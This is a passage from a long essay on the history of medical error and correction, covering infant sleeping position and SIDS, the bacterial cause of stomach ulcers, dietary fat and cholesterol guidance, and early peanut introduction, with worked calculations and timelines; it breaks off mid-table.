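Parents had already started to move away from front sleeping. In East Anglia, the share of babies sleeping on their fronts fell from 37% to 19% between 1989 and 1990, and SIDS deaths in England and Wales had been falling since 1988. Newspaper coverage can hardly explain this, because only seven articles in The Times and the Guardian linked the deaths to sleeping position before 1991. Hilliard and colleagues suggest mothers talked to one another and grandmothers remembered the older practice, but they admit they are guessing.

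The UK rate of sudden infant death fell from 2 per 1,000 births in 1989 to about 0.5 in the decade after the campaign, according to the Lullaby Trust, and many other countries recorded falls of 50 to 70%. Relabelling deaths under other causes cannot account for the British fall, because other deaths of babies over a month old also declined between 1988 and 1992. But the decline in other deaths suggests that something besides sleeping position was helping. *Knowledge Assessment of Correct Infant Sleep Practices and Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* notes that the campaigns in various countries also warned parents about smoking and overheating.

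### Counting the avoidable deaths

Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 could have saved more than 10,000 babies in the UK, and at least 50,000 across the rest of Europe, the USA and Australasia. For the UK figure, they assumed that without the harmful advice, SIDS deaths after the first month of life would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births each year, the rate in the year after the campaign. Deaths above that rate in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991 totalled 11,000, or nearly 12 a week.

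The odds ratio offers a separate check. Let R be the death rate among babies who do not sleep on their fronts. Because SIDS is rare, the odds ratio (OR) is almost the same as the ratio of the two death rates, so babies on their fronts die at a rate of about OR × R. If a share p of all babies sleep on their fronts, then

overall death rate = R × (1 + p(OR − 1))

If nobody slept on their front, the rate would be R. The share of deaths that would be avoided is therefore

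avoidable share = p(OR − 1) / (1 + p(OR − 1))

In Avon, p, the share of babies who slept on their front, was 0.58. The avoidable share of deaths is then 53% with the earlier odds ratio of 2.95 and 77% with the later one of 6.91. At 2 deaths per 1,000 births and about 700,000 births a year in England and Wales, that is roughly 740 to 1,080 avoidable deaths a year at the end of the 1980s. Subtracting 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births from 2 gives 980 deaths a year, which is within that range. *Sudden infant death syndrome and prone sleeping position* (2009), a review by epidemiologists who had worked on the question, likewise attributes a major role to front sleeping in over half of SIDS deaths in developed countries at that time.

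So the total for deaths caused by front sleeping is believable, though the method attributes the whole fall in deaths to the change in sleeping position. The claim that a review in 1970 would have prevented them all is weaker, because the London figures had not yet been published and even a convincing review would have taken some years to change what books and nurses advised and what parents did. The figure of 50,000 for other countries is harder to check, because the paper does not show the calculation.

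### The five dates

| Date | Front sleeping |
|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | Mid-1950s |
| Contrary evidence appears | 1970–1972 (two small studies), 1986 (five studies) |
| Decisive test | 1988–1991: case-control studies, then the fall in deaths in New Zealand |
| Official guidance changes | 1991 in the UK, 1992 in the USA |
| Practice changes | From about 1989 in England |

The first official American advice allowed babies to sleep on their side as well as their back, and the American Academy of Pediatrics did not withdraw the side option until 1996. In England, the correction took about 17 years from 1972, when Carpenter's figures were published, and about three years from 1986. Most of the delay therefore falls in the years when researchers had data on sleeping position and had not published them.

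## Stomach ulcers and the bacterium that causes most of them

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and treated them mainly by reducing acid. But the main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and a short course of antibiotics usually cures the disease. Several researchers had published sightings of bacteria in the stomach, but few ulcer specialists thought they mattered. With cot death, by contrast, researchers had left the important data unpublished.

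Ulcers were common. The science blog Absolutely Maybe estimates that perhaps 10% of people in developed countries had them, and that a tenth of those had surgery.

### What the acid theory rested on

Karl Schwarz coined the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes the evidence that later made it persuasive. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers. In 1943 he introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve responsible for acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Acid-reducing drugs such as cimetidine then healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on placebo. The ulcers usually returned when patients stopped the drug and healed again when they restarted it.

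This was much better evidence than cardiologists had for the rhythm drugs, because the treatments healed the ulcers themselves instead of only improving a surrogate outcome. But it showed only that acid keeps an ulcer open. The relapses hinted that the drugs had left some other cause in place.

By 1950 many specialists already thought ulcers had several causes. Franz Alexander had proposed in 1934 that ulcers came from suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed, and a sharp rise in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War made stress look important. Sullivan and McKell (1950) described an ulcer as the result of a ratio of harmful factors, such as personality, emotional strain and heredity, to the body's resistance. They did not mention bacteria. A theory with so many factors is hard to refute, because one of them will fit almost any patient.

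Bacterial theories also had a poor record. Early in the century Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, and Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from the teeth and tonsils, which he advised surgeons to remove. Other researchers could not reproduce either man's results.

The acid theory also affected how people judged treatments. Bismuth, an old stomach remedy, is highly toxic to *H. pylori*, but American manufacturers left it out of their antacids after 1950 because it neutralised very little acid.

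### Palmer's study of 1,180 people

In 1940 Freedberg and Barron reported spiral bacteria in about 40% of the surgical stomach specimens they examined. They stressed that researchers should look for the bacteria with a silver stain rather than the routine stain, hematoxylin and eosin.

Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, then looked for the bacteria in 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. He took samples of the stomach lining with a suction instrument and reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria. Probably more than half of Americans carried *H. pylori* at the time, so a sound method should have found it in hundreds of his subjects. Palmer had used the routine stain, although he cited Freedberg and Barron's paper. The stain probably explains most of why he missed the bacteria, but perhaps not all, because Robin Warren,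 who rediscovered them in 1979, first noticed them before he asked for a silver stain.

According to the usual history, Palmer's result ended the search. In 2002, Fukuda, Barry Marshall (Warren's collaborator) and colleagues wrote that the result established a dogma that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and that the subject attracted little attention for the next 20 years. Most versions of this story go back to Warren and Marshall, who had reason to think their field had neglected the idea.

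Radomski and colleagues tested the story by searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's paper. Of the 162 they could analyse, 145 contained the string "acid". Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. A wider search found 10 ulcer papers that mentioned bacteria at all in that period and 13 in 1954–64, so Palmer's paper did not cause a visible drop.

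The count may have missed some articles, because it covers one database and one language, and software had indexed almost half of the articles without human checks. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* quotes the gastroscopist Schindler, who wrote in 1947 that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause of chronic gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, "in a single case". Palmer may have discouraged the few people who were still interested, but most specialists had lost interest before he published.

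### Warren and Marshall, 1979 to 1984

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, saw spiral bacteria in a stomach sample from a man with indigestion. Over the next two years he found them in many more samples, usually alongside gastritis. Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981. They then studied 100 patients who were having an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible viewing tube into the stomach (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*).

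They could not grow the bacteria at first. *H. pylori* grows more slowly than most bacteria, and laboratory staff threw the culture plates away after 48 hours, the normal practice for throat and gut samples. More than 30 attempts failed. Over the long Easter weekend of 1982, they left a plate in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

The results came in October 1982. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium, and so did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting but rejected his. He and Warren published two letters in The Lancet in 1983 and the full study in 1984.

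Sceptics reasonably objected that the bacteria might have been living harmlessly in stomachs that something else had damaged. More than 65 of the 100 patients carried the bacterium, but fewer than half of those had an ulcer.

In July 1984 Marshall tried to answer part of this objection by infecting himself. According to the Lasker Foundation, he had a technician scrape the bacteria from two culture dishes into beef broth, which he drank. Good Morning America (2009) reports that he soon had stomach pain, nausea and vomiting, all signs of the gastritis he had hoped to cause. The experiment had one subject and no control, and it tested for gastritis, not ulcers. In the 1970s, volunteers in an American study of stomach acid had apparently infected one another by accident through shared equipment, and more than half developed gastritis. More than 15 years later they still carried the bacterium,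 but few had developed ulcers.

### The treatment trials and the 1994 statement

The most persuasive test was to remove the bacterium and see whether the ulcers came back. Early trials were unimpressive because the drugs were weak. In a large study, bismuth with one antibiotic may have cleared the infection in only about a quarter of patients.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 80% of ulcers return within a year if the infection remains and 10% if it goes. If the drugs clear the infection in a quarter of patients, the relapse rate in the treated group is

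0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 80% = 62.5%

The trial would compare 62.5% with 80%, although the benefit for each patient who lost the infection was far larger. Researchers could see that benefit only by finding better drugs or by comparing patients who had cleared the infection with those who had not. That comparison could mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Coghlan and colleagues in 1987, Rauws and Tytgat in 1990 and Graham and colleagues in 1992 all found that ulcers rarely returned once the infection was gone. Thagard reports a cure rate of 90% for duodenal ulcers after the bacterium is eradicated. The rate is lower for stomach ulcers, about 35% of which come from aspirin and similar painkillers.

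In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that infection appeared to play an important contributory role in ulcers, and recommended antibiotics. In 1997 Thagard still called the bacterial theory "somewhat controversial", but he reported that most of the field by then saw ulcers as bacterial and treatable with antibiotics.

The change in treatment is harder to date. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, says that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. This is probably an overstatement, since the article appeared only 22 years after the first Lancet letters. But accepting the theory and prescribing the drugs are separate steps, and family doctors may well have lagged behind specialists. Surgeons changed earlier. According to *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years*, planned ulcer surgery had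 ended by the early 1990s because doctors recognised the role of *H. pylori*. Acid-reducing drugs probably contributed too, so the end of surgery is a poor guide to when doctors accepted that the bacterium causes most ulcers.

### Was medicine slow?

Kimball Atwood, a physician, argues on Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of unproven treatments, that people who call this a story of stubborn doctors are judging with hindsight. The acid theory had data behind it, and acid-reducing drugs worked. Flexible endoscopes, which made it safe and simple to sample the stomachs of living patients, became widely available only in the late 1970s. Researchers first cultured a helicobacter in 1968, from mice. Antibiotics have side effects, and Atwood thinks doctors were right to want a bacterium identified before treating a supposed infection. He points out that early in the twentieth century some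 psychiatrists blamed insanity on bacteria and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and colons.

The dates after 1982 mostly support him. Researchers in several countries confirmed the link between the bacterium and ulcers within about a year, and the official American recommendation came two years after Graham's trial. Doctors were sensible to wait for treatment trials before giving antibiotics to millions of people.

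His defence is weaker for the four decades before that. Researchers could study ulcer patients without an endoscope, because surgeons routinely removed parts of the patients' stomachs. Freedberg and Barron used such tissue in 1940 and reported which stain to use. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones saw spiral bacteria in 80% of their stomach ulcer samples, but the only organism they could grow was a different one.

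Atwood himself describes the episode that fits his argument worst. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided in 1958 that ulcers were infections and began treating them with three antibiotics and vitamin A. He claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients, but his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would take his pill and 50 the standard treatment. The authorities refused, and in 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

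Lykoudis never identified the bacterium, which Atwood considers the main weakness in his case. That was a good reason not to approve the pill but a much weaker reason not to test it, because a trial can show whether ulcers heal without showing why. Still, officials could not easily have told Lykoudis from a quack, and Atwood is probably right that most doctors in Lykoudis's position would have been wrong.

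### Zollman's model of two treatments

Philosophers of science have used the ulcer story to argue that scientists can share results too freely. Kevin Zollman explored this idea in 2007 with a computer simulation, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal.

1. Each doctor in a group must choose between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B succeeds either slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + e, or slightly less often, with probability 0.5 − e. In fact B is better, but the doctors do not know that.
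2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B and those below use A.
3. In each round every doctor treats n patients and shares the results with certain colleagues, who are the doctor's neighbours in the network.
4. Each doctor updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a belief by how much better that belief predicts the new data. If B succeeds k times in n patients, then

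new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e)/(0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

5. The simulation stops when everyone uses A, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

Results from A do not help anyone judge B, because everyone already knows A's success rate. So once the whole group has switched to A, no one collects new data on B and the mistake is permanent.

Zollman set e at 0.001 and n at 1,000. B then succeeds 501 times in an average batch, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. In about 46% of batches B succeeds fewer than 500 times, which lowers the doctors' belief in B. If a doctor with a belief of 0.52 in B sees 480 successes, her odds are multiplied by about 0.85, so her belief falls to 0.48 and she switches to A. Roughly one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer.

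If everyone is connected, everyone sees the same unlucky batches, and the whole group can give up on B at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others, a bad run reaches few people and some doctors go on testing B. Zollman found that densely connected groups settled faster but more often settled on the worse treatment. He found the same pattern in a 2010 version that allowed doctors a wider range of beliefs about B's success rate. He also found that doctors with stubborn initial opinions could help the group by keeping both treatments under test for longer. Researchers have since used similar simulations to study what happens when many scientists rely on the same AI tools.

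*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate of 0.501, the ring chose correctly 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group 20.

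Sparse networks therefore help only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data and nearly equal treatments. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having scientists keep exploring the less popular option or requiring more data before drawing a conclusion. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities meet these narrow conditions.

Ulcer research probably does not fit the model, in which an unlucky batch of results changes everyone's mind. Antibiotics prevented most relapses and acid-reducing drugs did not, so even a modest trial with effective drugs would have shown the difference. If Radomski and colleagues are right, Palmer's study was also not such a batch. They could think of no other historical case that clearly fits the model.

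In the model, once nobody is testing an option, nobody collects the data that could restore confidence in it. This happens whatever the shape of the network, and it does match the history. Ulcer specialists spent the 1950s and 1960s comparing ways to reduce acid, and none of those comparisons could have produced evidence about bacteria.

### The five dates

| Date | Stomach ulcers |
|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | By the 1940s |
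| Contrary evidence appears | 1940 (small and inconclusive), 1983–1984 |
| Decisive test | 1987–1992: trials in which ulcers rarely returned after the infection had gone |
| Official guidance changes | 1994 in the USA |
| Practice changes | Early 1990s for planned surgery, probably the mid to late 1990s for antibiotics |

The correction took ten years from 1984 to reach official guidance, and probably a few more to reach most patients. Counting from 1940 would add 44 years, but Freedberg and Barron had shown only that the bacteria were present in the stomach, and hardly anyone then investigated what they did there.

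## Official advice on fat, cholesterol and peanuts

Ulcer researchers could test their theory by clearing the infection and waiting a year to see whether the ulcers came back. Diet researchers rarely have such a quick test. In 1961 the American Heart Association, a medical charity, began advising people to change the fats they eat, and nutrition scientists still argue about part of that advice. Around 2000, paediatric bodies began telling parents to keep peanuts away from babies at risk of allergy, and in 2015 a single trial of 640 infants showed that this advice was harmful.

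### From heart patients to the whole country, 1961 to 1980

The 1961 advice was for people who had already had a heart attack. They were to eat less saturated fat, which is plentiful in butter, meat and cheese, and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat, which is plentiful in corn and sunflower oil. The advice was based on the diet–heart hypothesis, which holds that saturated fat raises cholesterol in the blood and that this cholesterol then builds up in the arteries that supply the heart.

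The evidence in the 1950s came from population studies and short feeding experiments, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*. People who ate more saturated fat had higher blood cholesterol, and people with higher blood cholesterol had more heart disease. No randomised trial had yet tested whether heart patients who changed their fats had fewer heart attacks, and some scientists warned against mistaking correlation for causation. Blood cholesterol was a surrogate outcome, like extra heartbeats for the rhythm drugs.

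In its 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*, a US Senate committee under George McGovern extended the advice to everyone. It advised Americans to cut fat from 40% to 30% of their calories, saturated fat to 10%, and cholesterol in food to 300 milligrams a day, less than two eggs contain. They were to eat more starchy food instead. According to Wikipedia's article *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, the goals did not rest on a scientific consensus, and both the food industry and some scientists criticised them. The government published its first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* in 1980 and has revised them every five years since.

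By then researchers had tested the central claim in two randomised trials, one in Sydney and one in Minnesota. Both ended in 1973, but neither team had fully reported its results.

### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

Ivan Frantz led the Minnesota trial with Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the diet–heart hypothesis. From 1968 to 1973, they randomly assigned 9,570 residents of six state mental hospitals and a nursing home to one of two diets. The control diet was high in animal fat, ordinary margarine and shortening. The other used corn oil and corn oil margarine, and the kitchens mixed the oil into lean beef, milk and cheese so that neither patients nor staff could tell the diets apart. The corn oil diet cut saturated fat from 18.5% of calories before the trial to 9.2%, and raised linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in corn oil, from 3.4% to 13.2%.

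Keys had a formula for what this should do to blood cholesterol, in milligrams per decilitre, with each fat measured as a percentage of calories:

change in cholesterol = 1.3 × (2 × change in saturated fat − change in polyunsaturated fat)

Saturated fat fell by 9.3 points and polyunsaturated fat rose by about 10.9, so the formula predicts a cholesterol fall of 1.3 × (2 × 9.3 + 10.9), or about 38. That is 18% of the patients' average of 208. The measured fall was 13.8% among patients who stayed on the diet for at least a year, compared with 1.0% on the control diet. It was 18% among patients who missed almost no meals.

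The corn-oil diet lowered cholesterol much as Keys had predicted, but it did not reduce deaths. The team gave short conference reports in 1975. In 1981 Steven Broste analysed the patients' survival for a master's thesis, which nobody cited. Frantz published part of the results in 1989, without Keys as a co-author. According to *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, he reported 27.2 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the control diet. *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2016) gave the fullest account, 43 years after the trial ended. It drew on old magnetic tapes and paper files that Frantz's son Robert helped to recover.

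The most widely reported finding of the 2016 paper was that each 30-point fall in a patient's cholesterol went with a 22% higher risk of death. This does not show that corn oil caused the deaths. Ramsden and colleagues point out that the comparison is observational, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a particular fall in cholesterol. They found the same pattern in the control group, whose diet had hardly changed, which suggests that illness was lowering cholesterol in patients who were going to die anyway. Adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure did not remove the pattern, but these are crude measures of frailty.

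The autopsy results are also weak evidence, because the team could find only 149 of the 295 autopsy files. Those files recorded at least one heart attack, old or recent, in 31 of 76 people from the corn oil group and 16 of 73 from the control group.

Only about a quarter of the patients stayed on their diets for a year or more, and the average was about 15 months. The original investigators had expected any benefit to take a long time to appear. *Research Review*, the Harvard Nutrition Source's reply to the 2016 paper, called the trial's limitations serious. The trial is good evidence that switching to corn oil did not save lives within a year or two, but it provides little evidence about the effect of twenty years on such a diet.

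The Sydney trial was smaller but lasted longer. It enrolled 458 men who had recently had heart trouble and told about half of them to replace other fats with safflower oil and safflower margarine. *Analysis of 26 Studies of the Impact of Coconut Oil* gives death rates of 17.6% in the safflower group and 11.8% in the control group, or about 39 deaths and 28 deaths. By a simple comparison of these counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 13 trials. Ramsden's team, who also recovered these data and published them in 2013, pooled both trials with three others. The pooled risk of dying from heart disease was 13% higher on the vegetable oil diets, with a margin of error from 17% lower to 54% higher.

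Ramsden and colleagues conjecture that Frantz's team may have delayed publication because they wanted to know whether the theory or the trial had failed, because the statistical methods were new, and because reviewers might have rejected results so contrary to accepted belief. The effect resembled that of the unpublished lorcainide trial, since officials wrote the advice of 1977 and 1980 without seeing the largest test of the claim behind it.

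### A low-fat diet in 48,835 women

The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme whose hormone trials had already overturned the belief that hormone therapy protects the heart, also ran the largest test of low-fat eating. *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Howard, Van Horn and colleagues, 2006) reports the heart results. Between 1993 and 1998, the investigators randomly assigned 19,541 women aged 50 to 79 to a programme that aimed to cut fat to 20% of calories and add vegetables, fruit and grains. These women had 18 group sessions in the first year and one every three months after that. The other 29,294 women received printed advice, including a copy of the *Dietary Guidelines*.

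Over an average of eight years, the low-fat group developed heart disease at a rate of 0.63% a year, compared with 0.65% in the comparison group. The ratio of the two risks was 0.97, with a margin of error from 0.90 to 1.06. Strokes were no less common in the low-fat group.

The trial was mainly meant to test whether the diet prevented breast and bowel cancer, so it was a weak test for heart disease. The women cut their fat intake by only about 70% as much as planned, and fewer of them than expected developed heart disease. Howard and colleagues estimated that these shortfalls left the trial with only about a 40% chance of detecting a benefit. They had planned for a 14% fall in heart disease, so 70% of the change in diet might have given a fall of about 10%. A benefit that large is unlikely because it is at the very edge of the margin of error, but the trial cannot rule out a smaller one.

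The diet also cut the wrong fats along with the right ones. Howard's team used a formula for low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the kind most closely linked to artery disease:

change in LDL = 1.28 × change in saturated fat − 0.24 × change in monounsaturated fat − 0.55 × change in polyunsaturated fat

By the sixth year the low-fat group was eating 2.9 points less saturated fat than the comparison group, 3.3 less monounsaturated fat (the main fat in olive oil) and 1.5 less polyunsaturated fat. For these changes, the formula gives a fall in LDL of only about 2 milligrams per decilitre. By the same formula, replacing the 2.9 points of saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat would have lowered LDL by about 5. The measured fall was 3.55, still small. Advice to eat less fat of every kind could therefore do little for the heart, even if the assumptions behind it were right.

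### Three pieces of advice that specialists have dropped

Most specialists now reject the low target for total fat. The 2005 edition of the *Dietary Guidelines* replaced the old ceiling of about 30% of calories with a range of 20 to 35%, a year before the results of the women's trial came out. Later editions put more emphasis on the type of fat.

The 2015 edition also dropped the limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, after its advisory committee concluded that the cholesterol people eat has no appreciable link with the cholesterol in their blood. It still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as they could within a healthy diet, partly because many foods rich in cholesterol are also rich in saturated fat. The liver makes most of the body's cholesterol and usually makes less when people eat more. There was early evidence that cholesterol in food has little effect on cholesterol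 in the blood. The formula Keys published in the 1950s had no term for cholesterol in food, and the term he added in 1965 was small.

The most harmful mistake concerned margarine. Manufacturers made it by hardening vegetable oils with hydrogen, which creates trans fats. People who followed the advice to give up butter often switched to it. In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan showed in a feeding trial that trans fats raise LDL cholesterol and lower HDL, the protective kind. The United States required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, and from 2018 it made manufacturers stop using the hydrogenated oils that contained them.

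Ramsden and colleagues report that Keys and Frantz were well aware, before the Minnesota trial began, that trans fats raise cholesterol. The trial's control diet contained a good deal of trans fat, which should have made the corn oil diet look better by comparison, but the corn oil diet still showed no benefit.

### What remains in dispute about saturated fat

Most reviewers still support the advice to replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, though the trials are less convincing than such firm advice suggests.

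The standard summary is *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*, a 2020 review by Lee Hooper and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. They combined 15 randomised trials that lasted at least two years, with 56,675 participants. People who cut down on saturated fat had 17% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%). Among people without heart disease, 56 would have to cut down for about four years for one of them to avoid such an event. Cutting down had little or no effect on deaths.

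The Women's Health Initiative supplied about 86% of the participants and found almost no effect. The 17% figure therefore comes mainly from the smaller trials, many of which replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Pooling by a method that allows for differences between trials gives these small trials much more influence than their size alone would. This may be fair, because the Women's Health Initiative tested a different diet, but it makes the conclusion depend on older and weaker studies.

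The choice of trials matters too. According to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*, Cochrane left out the Minnesota experiment because its patients were on the diets for too short a time. Some reviews that found saturated fat harmful included a Finnish study of 4,000 people in mental hospitals, which was not properly randomised. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, which argues the sceptics' case, says that the benefit in the Cochrane review was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers kept only trials that had succeeded in reducing saturated fat. If cutting saturated fat prevents heart disease, those trials should show it most clearly, although leaving trials out also widens the margin of error.

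Defenders reasonably reply to the finding on deaths that heart disease takes decades to develop, so a trial of a few years contains few deaths that a diet could have prevented. *Top 10 dietary strategies for atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk reduction* also points out that people who give up saturated fat have to eat something else. If they eat white bread and sugar, their LDL cholesterol may fall but other blood fats get worse, so studies that ignore the replacement can miss a real benefit. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutrition researcher, replied to the Minnesota paper that reversing the shift towards polyunsaturated fat "would almost certainly result in great harm". Trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs also support the defenders, because people whose LDL falls have fewer heart attacks. But a drug and an oil may lower LDL in different ways and have different side effects, which is a difficulty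 for both sides.

Other critics accept that some saturated fat is harmful but object to treating all of it alike. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* argues for judging whole foods, because the pooled trials do not separate saturated fats by source. Cheese, for example, raises LDL compared with unsaturated fats, but people who eat more dairy do not have more heart disease.

Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025) may have narrowed the disagreement by separating people by their risk of heart disease. They reviewed 17 trials and found little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk. For people at high risk, they found important reductions in deaths and heart attacks, mainly when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat, but rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty. The finding on deaths is less secure than the one on heart attacks. 2 Minute Medicine's *Reducing saturated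 fat decreases mortality in high risk individuals* gives the overall risk of death as 4% lower, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 6% higher. The estimate of 6 deaths prevented per 1,000 high-risk people depends on that figure.

### The 2026 edition

The US government released the current edition, *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, on 7 January 2026. It recommends keeping saturated fat to at most 10% of total daily calories, the same limit as in 1977, and sets no ceiling on total fat or cholesterol. It also recommends three daily servings of dairy, including full-fat dairy, and lists butter and beef tallow as options for cooking.

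These recommendations are hard to follow together. On 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain roughly 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat, cheese or eggs. In the American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026), cardiologists likewise concluded that anyone who ate the recommended servings of meat and full-fat dairy along with butter and tallow would exceed the limit.

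According to the National Law Review, the administration set aside the report of the scientific committee that had spent years preparing the edition, and published its own shorter guide. No new trial prompted the change of emphasis. The timing of a change in official advice may therefore reflect a new government more than new evidence.

### Peanuts

In 1998 the UK Department of Health, worried by a rise in peanut allergy, advised that children from families prone to allergies should not eat peanuts until they were three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. The reasoning was that babies who were never exposed to peanut could not become allergic to it. But no trial had tested this, and the advice did not stop the rise. In American surveys, the share of children with peanut allergy rose from 0.4% in 1999 to about 2% in 2010, according to *Addendum guidelines for the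 prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*. The rise had begun before the advice, so avoidance cannot have been its only cause.

The first strong contrary evidence came from a comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel. The two groups had similar ancestry, but peanut allergy was about ten times as common among the British children. British parents mostly kept peanuts away from babies, whereas Israeli parents often gave them Bamba, a puffed corn snack coated in peanut butter, as one of their first solid foods (*Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*). Other differences between the countries could have explained the gap, so Gideon Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues in London set up a trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP).

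Researchers recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, because these babies were the most likely to become allergic to peanut. Doctors first pricked each baby's skin with a little peanut extract and measured the swelling. They turned away another 76 babies whose strong reaction suggested that they were already allergic. The researchers then randomly assigned the 640 either to eat peanut or to avoid it until the age of five. The first group was to eat the equivalent of about three teaspoons of peanut butter a week, spread over at least three meals. When the children were five, doctors gave them peanut under supervision to test for allergy.

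| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 babies) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Slight reaction (98 babies) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All babies | 17.2% | 3.2% |

According to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, eating peanut prevented about four in five peanut allergies, or one case for every seven babies who ate it. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that most of the protection lasted after these children stopped eating peanut for a year, which suggests that it did not depend on eating peanut regularly.

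The American academy withdrew the old advice in 2008 and the UK withdrew it in 2009, before the trial reported in 2015, because nobody had found evidence that avoidance helped. Neither body told parents to give babies peanut early instead. The US guidance of 2017 did recommend this, with babies who had severe eczema or egg allergy starting at 4 to 6 months, usually after an allergy test, and babies with milder eczema starting at about 6 months. The 2026 *Dietary Guidelines* contain much the same advice.

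Evidence on what has happened since is mixed. Gabryszewski and colleagues searched the medical records of American paediatric practices and reported in 2025 that new diagnoses of peanut allergy in children under three had fallen by more than 40% after the 2017 guidance. Soriano and colleagues tested one-year-olds in Melbourne before and after a similar change in Australian guidance and reported in 2022 that the share with peanut allergy had fallen from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Australian study is the more reliable measure of how many children are allergic because it tested them directly, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful fall. Neither study randomised anyone, and the drop in American diagnoses could partly reflect changes in which children doctors send for testing.

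### Why peanuts needed only one trial

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who develop a disease in the two halves of a trial, the number needed in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With LEAP's peanut allergy rates of 13.7% and 1.9%, a trial needs about 77 people per group to detect the difference. In the low-fat diet trial, about 5.3% of the comparison group developed heart disease over the eight years. If the diet had prevented a tenth of those cases, a trial would need about 27,000 people per group to detect the benefit, even if it began on the first day and everyone kept to the diet.

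The peanut trial had other advantages. Allergy develops within a few years of birth, while arteries narrow over decades, so LEAP could measure the allergy itself instead of a surrogate. Parents had to change only one food, which is easier to keep up than a new way of eating. Avoiding peanut also leaves the rest of a baby's diet much the same, whereas an adult who gives up butter must replace a large part of the day's calories, and the result depends on what replaces it.

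The advice on fat also combined several claims, about total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol in food and vegetable oils. Each needed its own test, because evidence against one did not settle the others. Nobody could test them all in one trial like LEAP. To settle the question of saturated fat alone, a trial would have to control what tens of thousands of people eat for a decade or more. Ramsden and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone will repeat even a trial of Minnesota's size.

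### The five dates

| Date | Cholesterol ceiling | Low total fat | Trans fats in margarine | Avoiding peanuts |
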